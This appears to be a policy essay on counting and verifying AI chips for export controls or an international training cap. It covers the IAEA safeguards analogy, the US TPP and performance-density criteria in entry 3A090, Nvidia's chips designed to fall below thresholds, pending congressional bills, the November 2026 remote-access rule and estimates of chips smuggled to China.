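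The IAEA could make some improvements without new law, chiefly by assessing each state as a whole instead of one facility at a time. Other improvements required states to accept new duties. In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text for these duties, which a state can add to its existing agreement.

The IAEA glossary lists some of what a state must then report: its uranium mines, uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for the ordinary procedures, exempted material, and certain waste that still contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can also routinely request access to more places, without the confrontation of a special inspection. The extra reports make it harder to hide a plant, because a hidden plant still needs uranium, and inspectors can compare what the mines produced with what the declared plants received.

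The IAEA holds that the comprehensive agreement already gives it the right to verify completeness, though a few states dispute this. Even so, it will not report that a country has no undeclared material unless a protocol is in force. When it does make such a finding, it calls it the broader conclusion. The wording for other states is narrower:

| Agreements in force | What the IAEA concluded stayed in peaceful activities | States |
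|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation finished | All nuclear material | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation unfinished | Declared nuclear material | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material | 45 |
| Item-specific agreement (India, Israel and Pakistan) | Items under safeguards | 3 |

The first two rows are the IAEA findings for 2024, and the other two come from a report by Nuclear Engineering International on the findings for 2023.

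The caution makes sense because a search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found any hidden material. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state is hiding material. If inspectors would find it 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%. If they would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. The protocol moves inspectors from something like the first search towards the second. It is still no guarantee, and the evaluation can take years. According to a 2026 EU statement to the board, published by the EEAS, the bloc's diplomatic service, 63 states with both agreements in force were still waiting for the broader conclusion.

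### How far the comparison holds for chips

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms without anyone being sure, ten times what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so counting them has no such measurement error. If the factories supply their lists of serial numbers, inspectors can look for every chip whose number is missing from the registry. They could not have done this in South Africa, because uranium has no serial number and its owner can melt it down and mix it with other uranium.

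Inspectors could also visit the few factories that make AI chips and find out how many they produce, as Wasil and colleagues propose. At least for future production, a registry that started at the factory would need much less reconstruction than the IAEA had to do in South Africa.

Finding a chip that has already left the factory is much harder. A dust sample from a wall can reveal nuclear work long after the material has gone, but a room that held H100s last year contains no comparable trace. Running chips use electricity and give off heat, which Wasil and colleagues suggest detecting with power-grid data and infrared satellites. They also list ways to hide a data centre, such as building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or putting it inside a power plant. These detection methods would work better for large sites than small ones. Sixteen H100s use roughly 16 kilowatts, about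 as much as a powerful home car charger, and chips in storage use no electricity.

An old gap in an inventory matters less for chips than for nuclear material, but only under some policies. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a bomb's worth that went missing in 1990 would still be enough for a bomb today. A missing batch of chips with 2% of the world's computing power would have only 0.3% after two years if the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year. That decline is reassuring if a policy aims to limit a rival's share of computing power, but not if it sets a fixed cap on training, because the chips themselves are no less powerful.

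The number of chips makes both correctness and completeness more laborious to test. Inspectors can check millions of entries by sampling them, but a search for missing chips would have to consider a great many ordinary commercial buildings. This is because many small organisations buy AI chips for lawful work, whereas hardly anyone has a private reason to own plutonium.

An inspector also learns less from accounting for a registered chip than from accounting for declared nuclear fuel, because the chip can take part in a forbidden training run without moving, while fuel has to leave its declared facility, or at least change, before it can become part of a bomb. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are still easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical. They judge that nobody can yet verify rules about what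 data centres compute, but that about five years of serious effort might make it possible.

The politics may be the weakest part of the comparison. The IAEA verifies completeness in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, have only voluntary agreements. Each offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses some to inspect but does not check that the list includes everything the country has. A worldwide limit on AI training would need that check in the United States and China, and nuclear safeguards provide no example of one in either country.

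## The technical line between covered and uncovered chips

An inspector who finds a graphics card in an office has to know whether it belongs in the registry, which depends on how the rule defines an AI chip. The United States has the most detailed definition in force and has revised it several times since 2022. Some of those revisions immediately added thousands of existing chips to the covered population.

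### Total processing performance

The American definition is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of goods whose export it restricts. The entry's text as of February 2025 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

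TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In one such operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Datasheets count that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. At 16 bits, an H100 peaks at 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 989 trillion operations, so its TPP is

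2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824.

The H100's TPP is almost the same at 8 bits as at 16 bits, because its speed roughly doubles. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts, so a designer can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in another format. The results differ a lot for Nvidia's B300, which performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 36,000, and about 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, for a TPP of 56,000. The extra 20,000 doesn't help a developer whose training method needs 8-bit arithmetic.

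The rule also bases TPP on a chip's "dense" speed, not the doubled speed that Nvidia often advertises. Recent Nvidia chips can reach the doubled speed by skipping half the multiplications when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Because TPP uses the highest dense speed the manufacturer claims, officials can work it out from a brochure, provided that the brochure is accurate. For chips that exporters want to sell to China under a newer policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to check the specifications, usually on a sample from each shipment.

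TPP can also be added up across all the chips in a data centre. A November 2026 rule on remote access uses a threshold of 12 million TPP per data centre or group of linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the combined TPP of about 758 H100s.

### The criteria in entry 3A090

If TPP were the only test, a designer could cut a powerful chip into several weaker ones and sell them together. The entry therefore has a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies. (Dies made with old-fashioned flat transistors don't count towards the area.) An H100 has a die of 814 mm², so its density is 19.4. The Bureau of Industry and Security combines the two measures in four criteria, and a data-centre chip that meets any of them is covered:

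| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Suppose a designer split the H100 into eight equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,978 and the same density as the H100, so paragraph a.2 would cover all eight. Ten equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,582, and the criteria would not cover them, because the minimum TPP is 1,600. But a buyer would have to connect ten of them to replace one H100, and links between packages are much slower than wires inside a die.

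A designer could instead lower the density by spreading the arithmetic over more silicon. A chip with a TPP of 2,399 is uncovered if its density is below 3.2, which requires about 750 mm² of silicon. That is close to the largest die that chip factories can print, so the manufacturer would pay for nearly as much silicon as an H100 uses to get 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance.

The rules are looser for consumer products. Paragraphs a and b do not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. A gaming card is therefore covered only if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and even then the exporter may be able to use a lighter procedure. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes this procedure as a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming chips.

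A chip's status can therefore depend on its marketing. Nvidia's RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,120 and a density of about 8.2. It is outside the entry because it is sold as a gaming card, but paragraph a.2 would cover the same card if Nvidia sold it for servers.

### How Nvidia responded to each revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the first version of the entry in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. In November, Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400. The H800 followed in 2023, with the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead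 of 900.

Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but developers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with the present paragraphs a and b. The revision removed link speed as a criterion and added density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). Every existing A800 and H800 now met the definition, although the hardware had not changed.

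Nvidia then prepared three data-centre chips for China, the H20, the L20 and the L2, each of which fits under a different part of the new criteria. Its RTX 4090 gaming chip was over the 4,800 line, so Nvidia also made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, and later an RTX 5090 D. The figures below are calculated from the chips' published speeds and die areas.

| Chip | Speed (trillions per second) × bits | TPP | Density | Under the October 2023 criteria |
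|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Covered |
| H100, H800 and H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Covered |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered; 32 below the 2,400 line |
| L20 | 239 × 8 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Not covered; density just under 3.2 |
| L2 | 193 × 8 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Not covered; 56 below the 1,600 line |
| RTX 4090 | 330 × 16 | 5,280 | 8.7 | Covered |
| RTX 4090 D | 294 × 16 | 4,704 | 7.7 | Not covered; 96 below the 4,800 line |
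| RTX 5090 | 838 × 8 | 6,704 | 8.9 | Covered |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 6.3 | Not covered; 50 below the 4,800 line |

The government had expected some chips to fall just below the control threshold. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" of weaker chips that exporters would have to report before shipping. The H20, L20 and L2 fell outside even this zone because they had too little computing power, or too little for their chip area.

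The H20 is an H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled and its memory improved. In April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government did not change the published thresholds in 3A090, so a registry based on them would have omitted the H20.

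The January 2026 rule loosened the controls. Until then the government had presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips bound for China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a bandwidth of 6,000 and a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% under the limit. Officials probably chose the limits to fit these two chips, since the Bureau of Industry and Security gives both as examples. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a new chip to fit under 21,000, as Nvidia had done with earlier limits.

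The government's likely answer to a licence application for the H200 has changed, but the chip is still in the covered population. An exporter still needs a licence for it, so a registry of controlled exports would still have to list every H200.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) estimates that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. These ratios are the B300's TPP of 56,000 divided by the TPP of the H20 and of the H200, respectively. They depend heavily on the B300's 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the gaps are about 15-fold and 2.3-fold.

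### Cases that the criteria handle badly

When a model writes text for one user, memory speed limits the chip, because it has to read nearly all of the model's numbers from memory for each word or part of a word. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 48 times a second. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can do this about 57 times. The H20 is therefore about 20% faster at this job, even though it has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the model for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the limit. TPP doesn't measure memory, so the H20's faster memory doesn't affect its score.

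The government has tried to control memory separately. Paragraph c of 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, but it excludes memory already packaged with a processor. In early 2025, a stack of this memory was therefore covered if it was shipped on its own but not if it was inside an H20.

The criteria apply to the whole integrated circuit, adding together the TPP and area of all the dies in the package. Two dies with the H20's specifications are not covered in separate packages, but in one package they have a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 2.9, so paragraph b.1 covers them. A reason for the difference is that two dies with a fast link work much more like a single chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the dies on Nvidia's old K80 board communicated through a relatively slow switch, while Blackwell's two dies have a fast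 custom link. Still, sharing a package is only a rough guide to how closely dies work together, and links between packages are also getting faster.

**Old chips in bulk.** Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so the criteria don't cover it. Eight V100s can do slightly more arithmetic per second than one H100, but they use more than three times the electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020 using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 30 times the amount at which monitoring would begin under the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Running at 50% of peak speed, as assumed earlier, about 500 V100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty's ban begins, within a year.

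An export control on advanced products can reasonably ignore the V100, but a training cap that used the definition in 3A090 would miss a large amount of computing power in older chips. A limit on a cluster's total capacity handles this better, because a large enough number of old chips would exceed it.

**Processors with built-in AI units.** The entry applies to any integrated circuit with digital processing units, whatever its maker calls it, and its list of examples includes neural processors and vision processors. Most consumer devices are far below the TPP threshold of 4,800. Microsoft requires the AI unit in Copilot+ laptops to perform 40 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320. Even if these units improved as fast as Nvidia's data-centre chips, they would need more than five years to reach the threshold. Server processors with built-in AI units will reach it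 sooner, and the allowance for consumer products doesn't cover them because their makers sell them for data centres.

A chip factory may not know how fast the finished chip will be, so the February 2025 text uses the number of transistors as a substitute for speed. The factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre AI chip unless an approved or authorised designer supplies the actual performance figures, or the factory or an approved packaging company confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion, so without figures from Apple the factory would have to treat it as a data-centre AI chip.

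### Should gaming cards be covered?

The best argument for exempting gaming cards is that so many people own them. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to individuals, through ordinary shops. A registry of even the most powerful cards would need the names and addresses of a great many people, and it would be out of date as soon as owners began selling their cards second-hand.

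The cards are also worse for AI than their TPP suggests. By TPP, 2.4 RTX 5090s equal an H100. But in training, chips usually add up the products at 32 bits to avoid rounding errors, and the RTX 5090 then runs at half speed. The TPP formula is based only on the numbers being multiplied, so it doesn't reflect this slowdown. On the more realistic comparison, 4.7 cards equal an H100. The RTX 5090 also lacks the fast links that Nvidia puts in its data-centre chips, and it has 32 gigabytes of memory compared with the H200's 141. Patrizio (2026), in *Can Nvidia's GeForce gaming GPU really be repurposed for AI computing?*, finds Nvidia's gaming and data-centre GPUs almost on par except for a large gap in memory.

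But buyers evidently think the cards are good enough for some AI work. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported in September that the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost over $5,000, up from $1,999 at launch. At $5,000 per card, enough cards to match one H100's 8-bit arithmetic performance cost about $12,000, roughly a third of the H100's launch price. When the price difference is this large, a card's marketing is a weak guide to its use.

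Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a verification scheme to exclude non-AI chips, as export controls do. They also warn that a government secretly breaking an agreement might spread a large training run over many modest sites. If training on mixed or dispersed hardware eventually became practical, an exemption that is harmless today could leave a good deal of usable computing power uncovered.

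For an export control, the exemption below 4,800 TPP seems about right, because it weakens the policy little and the alternative is to police shops. For a training cap, it would make more sense to ignore single cards and count large collections. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspections would begin at 16 H100s. That equals 38 RTX 5090s by TPP, and hardly any household has that many. But nobody would track the cards from the factory, so inspectors would have to rely on owners to declare their collections or find them some other way.

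### Fixed limits, moving limits, lists and committees

A fixed threshold is the easiest to apply, since anyone can check a chip against it using the datasheet, but it covers more kinds of product every year. The limit of 4,800 that the government chose in 2022 was just below the TPP of the A100, then two years old. The B300's TPP is nearly twelve times that limit. The best gaming card in 2020 had a TPP of about 2,270, less than half of 4,800, but its 2022 successor exceeded the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed in Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years. Over five years, speed therefore grows 11-fold and bandwidth less than 3-fold, so if a rule set fixed limits on both, the speed limit would soon be much stricter than the bandwidth limit.

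Existing chips keep their status under a fixed threshold unless the formula for measuring them changes. If TPP used the "sparse" speeds in Nvidia's advertising, for example, the H20 would score 4,736, and every H20 ever sold would be over the 2,400 line. Governments have changed a formula before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the measure for whole computers and set new control levels, following an agreement reached four months earlier in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls.

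A threshold can also move with the technology. The Wassenaar members raised their limit for computers in 2015, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, defended the H200 policy on similar grounds, arguing that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". If the limit of 21,000 rose as fast as Nvidia's 16-bit speeds have, the B300 would fall below it in about two years. A rising limit suits a government that wants to keep a rival a few years behind, but a cap on training would need a limit that falls as training methods improve.

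A list of named models is the hardest kind of rule to dispute, because an inspector can read the model name off the chip. But a list of the A100 and H100 would not have covered the A800 and H800 until somebody added them, and a company can invent new names faster than a government can publish rules.

The last option is to let a technical body decide which chips are covered. It could consider memory, links and actual use together, and act when a company has clearly designed a chip to fall just under the limit. The American letter about the H20 was a decision of this kind. But owners could no longer work out for themselves whether their chips are covered, and companies and governments would lobby whoever decides. For an international agreement, I expect that combining a published threshold with a technical body that can add exceptions would work better than either alone.

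To see how much the choice matters, imagine a country with 1,000 each of the V100, H20, RTX 5090, H100 and B300, and no exemption for gaming cards:

| Rule | Chips covered, out of 5,000 | Share of the country's total TPP |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 3,000 | 95% |
| Threshold raised to 21,000 | 1,000 | 68% |
| Threshold lowered to 2,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| List naming the H100 and B300 | 2,000 | 87% |
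| The same list after a technical body adds the H20 | 3,000 | 90% |

The first and last rules cover the same number of chips, but different ones. If a registry recorded only whether each chip was covered, officials could not use it to tell which chips a new rule covered. If it recorded each chip's model, speed, memory and link bandwidth, they could quickly reclassify the chips already listed. If the threshold fell, they would also have to find chips that nobody had been required to register.

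## Exported products as the covered population

Two H100s from the same production run meet the same technical definition, but one may need a licence when the other doesn't. American export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, changes hands abroad or goes to a new use there. Even a very powerful chip can stay out of the government's records if none of these happens.

### The events that bring a chip under export law

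The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, a re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. If Dell ships a server of H100s from Texas to Malaysia, it exports the chips. If the Malaysian buyer then sends the server to Vietnam, it re-exports them. If the buyer instead sells the server to another company in Malaysia, it makes an in-country transfer.

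On their own, these definitions would miss a lot of AI chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and many never enter the United States. American law reaches those chips through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under the export regulations if it meets the performance criteria and its maker used either certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Almost every factory able to make an H100 has such equipment, so a shipment of H100s from Taiwan to Malaysia counts as a re-export. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 kept the foreign direct product rule in force for these chips wherever in the world they are shipped, according to Morrison Foerster.

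A chip can fall under the regulations without needing a licence. For example, a German university can buy H100s without one, although a Chinese company needs one even for its office in Germany. A list of exported chips compiled from licence applications would therefore omit the university's chips.

The largest group of chips outside the licensing system is in the United States. When TSMC ships H100s to a data centre in Texas, no one needs a licence, and the owner can later sell them to another American company without telling the Commerce Department. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power keep much of it in the country.

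Chinese-made chips are a less obvious case. In May 2025 the Commerce Department advised that the foreign direct product rule probably covers Huawei's Ascend chips. But when one company in China sells to another, neither applies for an American licence, so the sale doesn't appear in American records.

### Two bills close to becoming law

Congress may soon add two more sets of requirements. Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The last senator whose approval they needed had given it the day before. Congress had not yet published the combined text or voted on it. The fullest recent versions of the two acts are amendments that members proposed to the House's defence bill in June. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026)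 reports that the bill the House passed had no comparable provisions, so the House probably did not adopt the amendments. Eastland's sources described the changes since June as minimal, but the details of the final act could still differ from the June drafts.

The Chip Security Act is meant to detect diversion. Representative Huizenga's draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), directs the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software that checks a chip's location by exchanging signals with a trusted server, a periodic inspection at the buyer's site, or a regular statement from an American operator that it can account for all its chips. The draft does not direct the department to require new hardware or a remote off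 switch. The department would have a year from enactment to issue the final rule, whereas a Senate version (U.S. Congress) allowed 180 days.

The draft covers chips and servers in entry 3A090 and related entries, along with similar products, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. An exporter could therefore ship a container of RTX 5090s without any tracking, even though the card exceeds the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.

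The draft would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and current user of each covered product, and to make designers, sellers and shippers supply the information. A complete record would list every data-centre AI chip that had left the United States or moved between foreign owners, but no chip inside the country, because the draft exempts those. Chips already abroad when the rule took effect would need no tracking mechanism until somebody moved them, resold them or changed their use. The department could still check where they were, because its power to verify locations covers products that "have been" exported.

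Huizenga's draft would also let the department waive the tracking requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the draft's reach.

Representative Mast's draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), requires a licence to supply a covered chip to a company that is located or headquartered in a "country of concern" or has an ultimate parent there. These countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other country under an American arms embargo that the Secretary of State designates. Supplying the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company would require a licence, but supplying an independent Singaporean company would not.

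Mast's draft also exempts chips that their makers do not sell for data centres. Its technical criteria are otherwise wider than those of 3A090, because a chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, whatever its arithmetic speed. The H20 would qualify because its bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second.

Within this population, the draft forbids all licences for "restricted" chips, which have a TPP of at least 21,000, or a performance density of at least 21 with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if it meets lower thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800. The H200 could still receive a licence because it is below the first two limits and was on sale before 2026, but a chip with identical specifications that went on sale in February 2026 could not. Officials would therefore need to record each model's launch date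 as well as its performance.

The licence requirement would begin on the day of enactment, and all existing licences for these buyers would end. The department would then have to refuse every new application until two weeks after it sent Congress a strategy for winning the "artificial intelligence race". The June draft sets no deadline for the strategy, so the refusals could last indefinitely.

Accounts of the final bill differ on how long the ban on the most advanced chips would last. Eastland gives at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call it permanent. Both descriptions could fit a ban with no end date but with technical limits that officials can revise after a set time. In the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), officials had to wait 18 months after submitting the strategy before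 revising the definition of a covered chip. The June draft extended the wait to 24 months. Both accounts report that the final bill restricts remote access to chips, which the June draft did not.

### What the licence records would contain

Mast's draft would require the department to send Congress each licence application at least 30 days before approving it, including the quantity and specifications of the chips and the intended buyer. A complete file of these applications would not identify individual chips or show whether the seller had shipped them. In November, Mast released records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. Lau and colleagues reported that none had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200 to China.

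The department would also have to certify that each sale would not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. To do that properly, officials would need an estimate of all the AI chips in both countries, including those that never needed a licence. The strategy for Congress would have to include an assessment of how many chips China makes for itself.

Even a provision for American cloud companies would require a count of domestic chips. A company the department designated as trusted could send chips to its own data centres in many foreign countries without the usual licence. To qualify, it would have to keep at least half of its covered chips' total TPP in the United States. An auditor could not check that share from export records alone.

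### The November rule on data centres

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, whether a chip needs a licence can depend on the customers of the data centre receiving it. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to an overseas data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. That group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s, and three racks of 72 B300s each exceed it.

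Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The rule covers the chips and servers in 3A090 and related entries, even after a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own product. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately and makes an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

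The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

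The table compares the data-centre control with the two June drafts.

| | Chip Security Act | AI OVERWATCH Act | November rule on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Export, re-export or in-country transfer | The same, if the recipient or its parent is in a country of concern | The same, if the data centre serves certain companies above 12 million TPP; also a later change to such use |
| Products | Data-centre chips and servers in 3A090 and related entries | Much the same, plus data-centre chips with fast memory or links | Chips and servers in 3A090 and related entries, except separate memory |
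| Destination | Any foreign country | Countries of concern, and their companies anywhere | Any foreign country |
| Start | Within a year of enactment | On enactment | 19 November 2026 |
| A complete record | Each covered chip abroad, with its location and user | Each licence application, with quantity, specifications and buyer | Each data centre above the limit, with its chips, customers, their owners and the computing power they use |

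No public body keeps the record in the last column. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau expects suppliers to hold evidence of how a data centre checks its customers. The information is therefore spread across many companies' private files.

Suppose that both bills are in force in their June form and tracking has begun. Six identical H100s could then have quite different obligations:

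| The H100 | Chip Security Act | AI OVERWATCH Act | November rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Virginia, owned by an American cloud company | None | None | None |
| New, going to that company's site in Malaysia, which has no Chinese customers | Tracking | None | Report |
| New, going to an independent Malaysian company | Tracking | None | Licence |
| New, going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Tracking | Licence | Licence |
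| In Malaysia since 2024, rented to a local company | None until it moves or changes user or use | None | None |
| In Malaysia since 2024, one of 800 rented to a Chinese company ever since | None until it moves or changes user or use | None | Licence |

### How an installed chip becomes covered

Until recently, most companies assumed that the chip in the last row needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the company sent the customer no hardware, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The bureau's guidance of 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they are. But it did not make data centres stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US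 Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

The November rule can require a licence for a chip that stays in its rack. Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company. Those 700 have a combined TPP of about 11.1 million, under the limit. If the operator rents the company another 100, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster point out that this is true even if the operator took no part in the original export. A list of shipments would not show the change, because no chips were shipped.

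Operators that were already above the limit when the rule began have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue the service. The bureau also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since a rule of October 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) questions this because the 2023 text did not expressly mention selling computing power as a service. If the bureau is right, a correct list of controlled chips for 2024 would have included many that their owners believed were outside the controls.

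The data-centre control does not apply to computing power rented from sites in the United States. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 800 H100s in Virginia without adding them to the covered population.

### An estimate of the smuggled chips

Licence records don't include smuggled chips, so the number that reach China has to be estimated from other evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers chips that physically entered China and excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

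Epoch AI made two estimates of this quantity and combined them. One, the diversion estimate, starts with cases of chips allegedly diverted from lawful trade in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In one, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, chips appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

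Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false claims and for chips that never arrived in China, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks is discovered. The estimate depends heavily on that share. A simplified calculation counts 75% of the alleged Supermicro diversion and half of the alleged Megaspeed diversion, the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, plus all the smaller cases. This gives about 190,000 H100e, or about 153,000 after applying Epoch AI's assumption that about 80% of the reporting is accurate.

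| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for nearly the whole range. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI's central value of 25% draws on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the study puts the upper end of the rate at 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

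The resale estimate starts by multiplying the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, following a method from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. The analysts assume 38 to 150 dealers that year and 20 to 200 in 2025, each usually selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They allow for larger volumes from April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20 and the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of chips had been smuggled. Some users probably arrange their own smuggling, so the analysts assume that dealers handle about 82% of the chips and scale the result up. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

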